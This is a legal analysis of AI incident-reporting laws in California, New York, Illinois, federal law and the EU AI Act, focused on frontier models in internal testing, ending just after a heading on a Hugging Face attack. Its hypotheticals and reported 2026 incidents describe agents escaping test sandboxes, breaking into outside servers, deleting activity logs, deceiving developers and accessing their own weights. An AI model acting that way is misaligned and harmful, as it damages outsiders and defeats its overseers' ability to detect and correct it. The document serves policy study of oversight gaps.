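SB 53's wording on discovery could allow developers to delay reports. Its deadline runs from the discovery of a *critical safety incident*, whereas NHTSA's deadlines start when a carmaker hears of a crash. A developer that sees a deleted log on 1 March and decides on 20 April that it demonstrates increased catastrophic risk could argue that its report is due on 5 May. The FDA limits the same problem in drug trials with a duty to investigate promptly, but SB 53 contains no such duty.

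Requiring developers to explain why an incident qualifies may also discourage borderline reports. A drug company can report a patient's reaction while denying that its drug caused it, but an AI developer that reports a deleted log as a precaution has to explain to the state why its model has become more likely to cause a catastrophe. That is uncomfortable to put in writing when the developer is unsure.

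If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. This deadline applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, and LawAI concludes that, except in cases of deception, harm will probably have to occur before an event qualifies. Suppose an agent gets loose in a hospital's network and could shut off the ventilators at any moment, but hasn't hurt anyone or deceived its developer. It would be foolish for the developer not to alert anyone, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

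### Whether testing counts as internal use

The duty to report covers unreleased models as well as released ones. None of the four kinds of incident requires the company to have released the model, and the reporting form includes a question about internal use, which would make little sense if only released models counted. The legislature's findings are narrower, describing incident reporting as a way to monitor AI "post-deployment", the same focus as the California report that inspired the law.

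SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", and there are good arguments for and against including training and evaluation. The definition of catastrophic risk lists a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Lawyers normally assume that each word in a list like this means something different, and training and testing sound like development rather than use. On this reading, an engineer who asks a model to write software for the company is using it internally, but one who runs it through a hacking test is not.

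The argument for a wider reading is that the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, other than mainly to develop or evaluate it. "Internal use" could therefore mean everything a company does with a model before that. Large developers must also explain publicly how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, and a model can do that in a test as easily as in ordinary work. The narrow reading seems to fit the wording slightly better, but it is hard to apply when a company has one model test another, because the model running the test is in internal use while the model being tested perhaps isn't.

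A company must report a critical safety incident that occurs in a hacking test whether or not the test counts as internal use. That classification affects only what the company puts on the incident report form. For the risk summaries that large developers send to the state, however, it could determine whether internal testing is included at all.

The Office of Emergency Services could publish its own view, but SB 53 expressly authorises it to adopt regulations only to recognise federal reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. This duty doesn't cover "critical safety incident" or "internal use".

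The legislature hasn't settled the question either. SB 813, a later AI law enacted in September 2026, added a new chapter to a different code and didn't change SB 53's definitions (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026). OpenAI asked the state in August to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

### Risk summaries

A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. According to the Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, companies should submit these summaries and incident reports through the same confidential portal.

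An incident report describes something that happened, while a summary gives the company's assessment of what might happen. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in February and looks around someone else's server without hurting anyone or hiding what it did. The company has no critical safety incident to report. Its April summary might conclude that the risk from internal use remains low, and the law doesn't expressly require the summary to mention the escape.

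SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that praised the company's containment without mentioning the escape could well be misleading. The company would have a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

The words "any assessment" are also a problem, because this part of the law requires a company to summarize the assessments it makes but doesn't set a minimum number. Large developers must publish and comply with a framework that covers internal risks, but they write it themselves. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to share information depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, companies have an incentive to assess less, or less rigorously.

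Late changes to SB 53 removed assessments of internal models from its public disclosure requirements, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The Office of Emergency Services must now restrict the summaries to its own staff who have a specific need to know. The law requires the office to review incident reports from developers but doesn't expressly require it to review the summaries.

### Penalties

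A large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty doesn't apply to them. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the committee's analysis. By comparison, a carmaker's maximum penalty for filing a federal crash report late passes $1 million after 36 days.

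The same maximum penalty applies when a large developer fails to follow its published framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI did this by not publishing promised risk assessments, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

California can also sue an AI developer under laws that don't depend on whether the developer had a critical safety incident to report. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the security of its testing, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

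### Employees who report

California protects any employee who tells the authorities about a suspected violation of law, and LawAI notes that this now includes a failure to report a critical safety incident. But the protection depends on a violation. A company has no duty to report a harmless escape, so an engineer who sees one has no violation to disclose.

SB 53 adds protection for some employees who warn of a danger even if nobody has broken the law. They must have reasonable cause to believe the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report the danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, and large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

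This extra protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For this purpose, the law uses a slightly wider definition of an incident, which includes theft of model weights that leads to property loss. The wider definition may extend the protection to security engineers who work to prevent such thefts, but it doesn't add to what the company must report.

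SB 53 doesn't protect contractors from retaliation, which is a serious omission because AI companies often hire them to test models. Someone at an outside evaluation firm who notices the deleted log in the coding test could lose the contract for speaking up. The law does protect employees, but LawAI puts the state's fine for retaliating against them at no more than $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. The employee can also sue, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating.

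### What the public will learn

The public can't obtain incident reports, risk summaries or these employees' reports under California's public records law. The legislature exempted them because they could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident. This is a fair concern, since a detailed account of how an agent escaped might help someone else's agent do the same. The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

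The public should get some information from an annual report that the Office of Emergency Services must send to the legislature and the governor from 1 January 2027. It will contain anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed. The attorney general must produce a similar report about whistleblowers. As CalMatters points out, the incident report won't identify the models involved. With so few developers, anonymity will also be difficult, and the office may have to leave out details that would make an incident worth studying.

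The incident counts will also be hard to interpret. SB 53 doesn't require companies to report how many tests or agent runs they conduct, so readers won't be able to calculate an incident rate from the report. Unlike companies testing self-driving cars in California, AI companies also don't have to confirm that they had no incidents. If the first report lists none, it could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to report, or that agents escaped in ways the definition doesn't cover.

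## New York, Illinois and the wider definition based on evidence of risk

California and New York considered a wider definition than the one in SB 53. It would have made an event reportable if the event showed that severe harm had become more likely, even if nobody was hurt. Governor Newsom vetoed the California bill that contained it. New York's legislature passed the wider definition in 2025, then replaced it with California's narrower wording before it took effect. Illinois also adopted the narrower wording but added independent audits.

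### How the wider definition worked

Under New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, an event had to meet two conditions. The first was that it belonged to one of four kinds, which the National Law Review summarised:

- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user asked for;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of the model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
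- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of the model.

The second was that the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through criminal conduct by a model acting largely on its own. Developers also had to report critical harm that had already happened. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a developer had 72 hours to tell the state's attorney general and its homeland security division. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident, or of facts that made it reasonable to believe one had occurred.

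Suppose an agent working on a coding exercise finds an internet connection that a tester left open. It guesses the password to a university's server and copies a file that might help. It damages nothing, and every step appears in the activity log. Nobody asked it to break in, so the event is of the first kind. It is probably also evidence of increased risk, because a model that breaks into a university to finish a routine task might do the same to a power company. SB 53 doesn't cover the event, because nobody was hurt and the agent didn't deceive its developer.

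Without the second condition, the list would have been far too broad. It would have covered any action no user requested, such as an agent tidying a folder. But the second condition left a lot to the company's judgement. A company that already suspected its model would break into servers could argue that it had learned nothing new from the university incident, so the risk had not increased.

The definition also had no exception for tests designed to provoke misconduct. If a model deceived its testers in most runs of such a test, the company might have had to report the result within 72 hours. That would have closed a gap in SB 53 but created more work for the most thorough testers.

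### The clause in SB 1047

New York's wording came from California. Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the New York bill in 2025, and MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes it as inspired by SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill, which Newsom had vetoed the year before. SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents to California's attorney general within 72 hours, and its list of events was almost the same as New York's.

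One difference was in the fourth kind of event, unauthorised use. SB 1047 covered it only if someone used the model to cause or materially enable critical harm, and New York left that condition out.

The other difference matters more for testing. Under SB 1047, an incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, whereas New York required evidence of increased risk. Stolen weights meet both standards, because the thief now has the model. The break-in at the university is harder to fit under SB 1047. It reveals that the model is dangerous, but the model was probably just as dangerous before the break-in. A regulator could reply that the open connection increased the risk while it lasted. New York's wording mostly avoids this argument, because its standard depends on what the event reveals.

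In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom argued that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, not by whether people used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to incident reporting in the message, but the reporting clause was lost with the rest of the bill. Much of the industry's opposition concerned other provisions, especially developers' liability for failing to take reasonable care against critical harm. Since the testing incidents of 2026, Wiener has said that Newsom should have signed the original bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

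### What New York changed

New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, say Governor Kathy Hochul actively uses this process. She approved the RAISE Act on that condition on 19 December 2025, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

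The table compares the version passed in 2025 with the amending bill, S. 8828, published by the New York State Senate (2026).

| Clause | As passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Unrequested autonomous behaviour | Reportable if it is evidence of increased risk | Dropped, apart from some deception of the developer |
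| Theft or escape of weights | Reportable if it is evidence of increased risk | Only if it causes death or injury |
| Failure of controls | Reportable if it is evidence of increased risk | Only loss of control that causes death or injury |
| Unauthorised use | Reportable if it is evidence of increased risk | Dropped as a separate kind |
| Tests designed to provoke misconduct | No exception | Exception for deception the test was designed to elicit |
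| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who must report | Large developers | All frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |

The legislature replaced the wider definition with SB 53's four kinds of incident, copied almost word for word. The university break-in would therefore have been reportable under the 2025 version but isn't under the amended one. Evidence of increased risk now counts only when a model deceives its developer, and the increase must be "material".

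Two of the changes made the law stricter by requiring more companies to report and lowering the threshold for severe harm. Neither helps much with internal testing, because most known incidents there have injured nobody.

When Hochul signed the act, she said it built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states. A common definition saves companies from assessing the same event under several tests, but that isn't a reason to choose the narrower definition as the common one. New York could also have kept its wider definition and accepted California's reports as meeting part of its requirements.

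The industry had wanted a narrower bill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk, though Anthropic took no official position. After Hochul signed the bill, Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the law and called for federal legislation.

Bores had defended the original bill by arguing that companies had not kept their voluntary commitments. "We're holding them to even less than what they promised," he said, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Even so, his co-sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, introduced the amending bill.

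### Where New York still differs from California

New York's deadline is much harder to postpone than California's. A developer might find a deleted activity log on 1 March but classify it as a critical safety incident only on 20 April. In California, it could argue that the report is due on 5 May. In New York, the 72 hours can start once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred. If the log provided those facts, the report is due on 4 March.

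The act sets the deadline at 72 hours from a "determination" that an incident occurred "or" 72 hours from learning the facts. A developer might claim that this wording lets it choose the later date. That reading would leave the second deadline with almost no effect, so a court would probably reject it.

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services may also adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements, which California's Office of Emergency Services has no express power to do. The New York office could try to require a short notice of every containment breach. Developers would object that the legislature had just removed such events from the act. The office could reply that the act allows "additional" requirements, but one of the act's examples is information after a critical safety incident, which suggests that the word refers to follow-up on events that are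 already reportable.

The act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. That almost certainly covers any widely released model. It may not cover an unreleased model that a company trains in Texas and tests in California, unless the model's agent reaches a computer in New York and so arguably operates there.

### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the third state to use the same core template.

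The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers to report the same four kinds of incident as California and New York do. From 1 January 2027, developers must report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, which avoids the ambiguity created by the "or" in New York's law. The penalties are the same as New York's.

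Illinois's reporting duty still doesn't cover the university break-in. Its lawmakers could have adopted New York's earlier definition but chose the narrower one, which is also closer to common practice elsewhere. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

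### Whether the Illinois audits could reveal unreported events

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The act requires an audit of "this Section", meaning section 10, which covers the company's published safety framework, transparency reports and summaries of risk from internal use. Incident reporting is in section 15, so the required audit does not cover it, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole act.

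Section 17 of the act offers some support for Skadden's reading. It lets a federal law substitute for the Illinois rules only if that law requires audits of both risk assessments and "critical safety incident reporting", on terms at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own. That condition would be odd if the Illinois audit had nothing to do with incident reports. Still, the clause that creates the audit is clear, and a court would probably follow it.

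The difference may come from how legislators arranged the act. An earlier print of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, contained a very similar audit clause, also limited to "this section". That print put the duty to report safety incidents in the same section, so the audit would have covered it.

Even on the narrow reading, an auditor could find out about the university break-in. Section 10 requires the framework to describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. An auditor checking whether the company follows its framework would have good reason to ask for records of recent containment breaches, and the company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

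The auditor then checks the company against a framework the company wrote, so the company largely decides what the auditor can fault it for. If the company promised to investigate every breach within two days but took three weeks over this break-in, the auditor must describe the deviation, provided it is material. If the company kept its promise, or never made one, the act doesn't require the auditor to mention the break-in.

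The state might not read about the event even if the auditor described it. The company may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state receives the redacted copy, and officials who ask to see the report get access "with redactions". The company must explain the nature of its redactions where it can, so officials might learn that it had withheld something. Since audits are annual, a February break-in might not appear in a report until the following year.

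The audits are therefore useful for checking how a company handles incidents, but they are a poor substitute for reporting them. They could be more useful if frameworks committed companies to recording near misses, because auditors could then check the records.

### Federal law

No general federal law requires AI developers to report events in internal testing that show severe harm has become more likely. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer to such a requirement than any federal measure since. It told the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

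In December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation, as the National Law Review notes. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. New York and Illinois both allow a federal reporting rule to replace their own if it is at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require companies to send it copies of the reports.

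The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is the federal law most likely to apply to an AI agent's break-in. It will require companies in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for finalizing it from October 2025 to May 2026.

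CIRCIA places the duty to report on the victim. If an agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers, the hospital has to report it if the rule covers the hospital, but the developer doesn't have to report that damage. The developer would have to report only if it was a covered company and its own systems suffered a substantial incident, for example if the agent disabled part of the developer's network while escaping.

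The hospital's report would describe the damage and perhaps the method of attack. It probably wouldn't explain why the agent attacked or how it got out of the test, because the hospital might not know that an AI agent was responsible, let alone whose it was.

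## European Union rules on research, real-world testing and serious incidents

Unlike the American state laws on frontier AI, the European Union's AI Act explicitly distinguishes laboratory testing from testing in the real world. It mostly exempts laboratory tests until the product goes on the market or into service. It is harder to decide how the Act applies when a laboratory test accidentally reaches the real world.

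The Act regulates both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A system is a complete tool, such as software that ranks job applicants, and a model is a component that may run inside many such tools. Article 73 requires companies to report serious incidents involving systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 55, which matters most to frontier developers, creates a separate reporting duty covering the most capable general-purpose models.

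### Where the research exclusion ends

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a system or model before the company puts it on the market or into service. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The current text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* keeps both rules after the 2026 amendments.

Suppose a company is building software to rank job applicants. While its engineers test the software on old applications, the Act doesn't apply. If they test it on people applying for real jobs, the exclusion no longer covers the testing, even though the company hasn't sold the software. California's rules for self-driving cars similarly begin to apply when testing moves onto public roads.

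The European Commission's *Article 3* defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose", outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The purpose of the test must be to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act.

Article 60 sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox. A sandbox is a scheme in which companies develop AI under an authority's supervision. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, education and credit scoring. The company must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval, though no answer within 30 days can count as approval. The company normally needs the informed consent of the people it tests the system on, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

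If a serious incident occurs during the test, the company must report it under Article 73. It must also fix the problem immediately, or else suspend or end the test. Under Article 76, the authority can also suspend the test or require changes to it (Springlex, 2024). The applicant-ranking company must therefore report serious incidents before its product is on sale, which few AI laws require.

The 2026 amendments added a similar but optional scheme for certain products, including motor vehicles. *Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk systems in these products if they adopt a framework for the tests.

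### When a sealed test reaches the internet

In the earlier example, an agent left its coding exercise through an open internet connection and copied a file from a university's server. In this version, the university is in Lyon and the testers thought they had sealed the test environment.

This arguably became real-world testing, because the server was neither a laboratory nor a simulation and the agent was still being tested when it got there. The exclusion does not cover real-world testing because the law aims to protect outsiders, who need protection at least as much when nobody planned to involve them. The EU's Court of Justice also tends to interpret exclusions narrowly.

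The definition mostly supports the opposite conclusion. Testers who believed the environment was sealed were not trying to gather data from a university or check whether the agent conformed to the Act there. The agent's intended purpose was to repair code. Article 60 is also written for planned tests, since a company cannot submit a plan for an accident or ask the university for consent beforehand.

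The end of the definition is confusing. It says real-world testing does not count as putting a system on the market or into service, "provided that all the conditions laid down in Article 57 or 60 are fulfilled". If a test had to meet those conditions to be real-world testing at all, a company could keep its exclusion by never seeking approval. The conditions make more sense as a limit on when real-world testing avoids being treated as putting a system on the market or into service. On that reading, a company that tries its software on real applicants without approval may have put the software into service, with all the duties that follow.

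The escape probably doesn't count as real-world testing. Even if it did, the developer might not have to report it, because losing an exclusion doesn't create a reporting duty. The duty in Article 60 covers only high-risk systems, and a coding agent isn't high-risk just because it is very capable.

The university may have to report the break-in. If the file contained personal data, EU data protection law generally requires the university to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Like the hospital under the American cyber incident law, the university would be reporting as a victim and might not know that an AI agent was responsible.

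### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Their providers must track and document serious incidents, and report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. They must report "without undue delay", but Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days.

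Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system is serious if it causes one of these results, even indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition is wider than California's. It covers an "incident" as well as a "malfunctioning", so a developer can't avoid a report by showing that its agent worked as designed and that a tester had misconfigured the environment. It also doesn't require physical injury. The retailer's $200 million loss, which California's loss-of-control clause doesn't cover, would probably count in the EU as serious harm to property.

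It is still a harm trigger, though, so whether the Lyon break-in counts as a serious incident could depend on which file the agent copied. If the agent copied computer code and damaged nothing, it probably caused none of the listed harms. But if it copied students' medical records, the developer may have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

Article 55 also refers to models, while the definition of a serious incident refers to systems, so a developer could argue that a model in a test isn't yet a system. This is implausible for an agent. Pistillo (2025) explains in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that a system combines a model with other components that let it affect the world. A model that can run programs and open network connections already has such components.

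### The Code's deadlines

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides some of the detail that Article 55 leaves out. Independent experts drafted it, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55, but they can demonstrate compliance in other ways.

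The chapter on safety and security sets a deadline for the first report of each type of harm.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

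A company gets less time to report a power cut than a death. A power cut or a cyberattack may still be spreading, so an early warning could help to contain it.

The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, not from the incident. If a university discovered a break-in on 1 March and the developer worked out on 20 April that its agent was responsible, the developer's report would be due on 25 April. A company can't wait for proof, however, because it must also report a causal link it suspects "with reasonable likelihood". Signatories promise to look for incidents in media reports, police reports and social media, which helps more with released models than with tests that nobody outside the company has heard of.

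The first report describes the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. While the incident is unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The company must also investigate the cause and report the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. It keeps the records for at least five years.

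Under the European Commission's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This principle should make companies more willing to report, as it does for drug sponsors, but *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, says it may not hold in practice.

### Cyberattacks and models that copy themselves

The Code explicitly covers cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". It defines exfiltration as the model itself or an unauthorised actor accessing the model's weights or transferring them from secure storage. A developer may therefore have to report an agent that opens the store containing its own weights, even if the agent copies nothing. In California, the developer would have to report this as unauthorised access only if it resulted in injury or death.

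It is less clear whether a breach must also cause one of the four harms in Article 3(49). The Code applies the Act's definition of a serious incident and gives it priority over any other interpretation. On a strict reading, if a spy steals the weights and nothing else has happened yet, there is no serious incident. The five-day deadline would then only shorten the reporting time for breaches that also cause one of these harms, such as serious harm to property.

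On the wider reading, signatories promised to report any serious cybersecurity breach. The Code's definition of "including" supports this, because it makes listed examples the minimum that a term covers. Exfiltration and cyberattacks would then always count as serious breaches, and a report on the break-in at Lyon would be due within five days, whatever file the agent took. This seems the better reading, since the drafters listed exfiltration separately. But the Code can't change the Act, so the Commission would have a weaker case against a company that never signed.

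Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered. For example, it is unclear whether companies have to report harmless breaches, which include many of the escapes that regulators would want to know about.

### Near misses

Signatories don't have to report a near miss as such. The Code defines one as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". For example, if an agent in a test finds a password for a hospital's network and a monitor shuts the agent down just before it logs in, the company has no incident report to file.

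The AI Office may still learn of a near miss in other ways. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the office a Model Report, which explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If a near miss materially undermines that explanation, the company must update the report within a reasonable time and send the office the new version within five business days of confirming it. A near miss can also require the company to reassess its safety framework. If the company later has to report a serious incident, it must include any patterns in its monitoring data that may be connected to the incident, such as a series of earlier near misses.

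A near miss involving an unreleased model could also trigger the update rule. Under the European Commission's Code, the rule applies to near misses involving "the model or a similar model", and a similar model is one with materially similar capabilities, tendencies and opportunities to act. If a prototype nearly gets into a hospital's computer systems and closely resembles a released model, the company may have to revise its report on the released model.

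This is slower and less reliable than a direct report. The company decides whether the near miss undermined its explanation, and a company that had already predicted such behaviour could say that nothing had changed.

### When a model's regulated life begins

Signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission says the life cycle begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. It includes all later development by the same provider, before or after release. On this view, a serious incident during an evaluation six months before release falls within the life cycle that the reporting commitment covers.

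That is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that the duties on providers should apply "once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market". The guidelines can't override any of this, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

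However, the Act gives some support to the Commission's view. Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold, or of learning that its model will meet it, and that can happen before training has finished. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development". These provisions would be odd if the Act did not cover a model's development at all until its release.

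One way to reconcile the texts is to read the duty as becoming binding at release but also covering events during development. A company that releases a model in September would then have to report an escape that happened in March. But the Code's five-day deadline would have passed in March, when the company may not yet have had any legal duty to report. The report would come six months after the escape, even though the rule is meant to give early warning.

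The consequences differ between models. The table assumes that an agent causes a serious incident during an internal test.

| Model in the test | Must the developer report? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A model already on sale in the EU | Yes | Article 2(8) excludes only testing before a model goes on the market |
| A new version, built on the pre-training run of a model on sale | Probably | The Commission treats it as the same model |
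| A model from a fresh pre-training run, meant for later release | Unclear | The life cycle has begun, but the model isn't on the market |
| A prototype that the developer only tests and never releases | Probably not | It never goes on the market |

The first row is easy to overlook. Internal testing continues after release, and Article 2(8) does not exempt a hacking test on a model that customers already use.

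The Commission's approach to the second row is more sensible than exempting a new version because it isn't on the market yet, as a developer could argue for regardless of where the weights came from. Companies constantly retrain their models and could otherwise call every version in testing a new model. But the duty to report then depends on whether a model reuses an old pre-training run, which outsiders can't see. Two unreleased models may have the same abilities and cause the same incident, yet the developer clearly has to report only the incident caused by the model that reuses an old run.

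The situation in the last row creates a bad incentive. If a prototype does enough damage in testing, the developer may decide not to release it, which also removes the strongest ground for requiring a report. The AI Office might then never hear about incidents alarming enough to end a project.

### Prototypes that a company uses itself

Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, argues that a prototype can enter the Act's scope without going on sale if its developer starts using it. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Under recital 97, a company that puts into service a system containing its own model should also count as having put the model on the market. If an American developer gives its engineers in Dublin an unreleased coding agent for their daily work, Article 55 could then apply to the model inside.

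The developer could object that, under Recital 97, the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It could argue that its coding agent only helps its own staff. That argument is less convincing if the agent writes the software that customers use, and it fails if the agent escapes and copies strangers' medical records.

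Another exclusion, Article 2(6), covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act doesn't define scientific research and development, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which separates small-scale scientific research under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. A small model that researchers train to be deceptive to study deception would qualify, but an agent that improves the training of the company's next product wouldn't. Pistillo concedes that scale is a poor guide in some fields, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and clearly scientific.

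None of this brings ordinary prototype testing into scope. Pistillo concludes that testing before internal deployment arguably remains excluded. But it can be hard to say when testing stops and use begins. If the engineers in Dublin have the prototype repair real faults in the company's software to see how well it does, and then keep the repairs, they are testing it and using it at the same time.

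### What the EU can enforce now

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among those powers. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

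The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened a few weeks before those powers began. A fine for failing to report in July would be hard to defend, but if a report was due in July and the company still hadn't sent it in August, the Commission could treat this as a continuing failure. It isn't publicly known whether the Commission has opened a case over any of the 2026 testing incidents. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean that companies failed to report.

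*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, explains that the law postponed the duties on high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment (a 16-month delay), and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products (a 12-month delay). Article 73 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk requirements, but it has little practical effect until those requirements apply.

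The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, but the draft expressly excludes the reporting duty in Article 55, so it wouldn't settle the questions about frontier models. It is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version. For now, developers of general-purpose models have to rely on the Act, the Code and the 2025 guidelines.

The Commission's power to request information may prove more useful than the reporting duty. The Commission can ask the provider of a model on the market for information it needs to check compliance, without first showing that a serious incident occurred. It could therefore ask what happened during the model's development, including about escapes that harmed nobody. If a prototype never went on the market or into use, its developer could reply that it isn't the provider of anything the Act covers.

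## The 2026 testing incidents and which laws required a report

During tests in 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into the computers of companies and a government that had no part in the tests. SB 53 was the only American law then requiring frontier developers to report incidents, because the reporting duties in New York and Illinois do not start until 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for the most capable models already applied, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

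### The attack on Hugging Face

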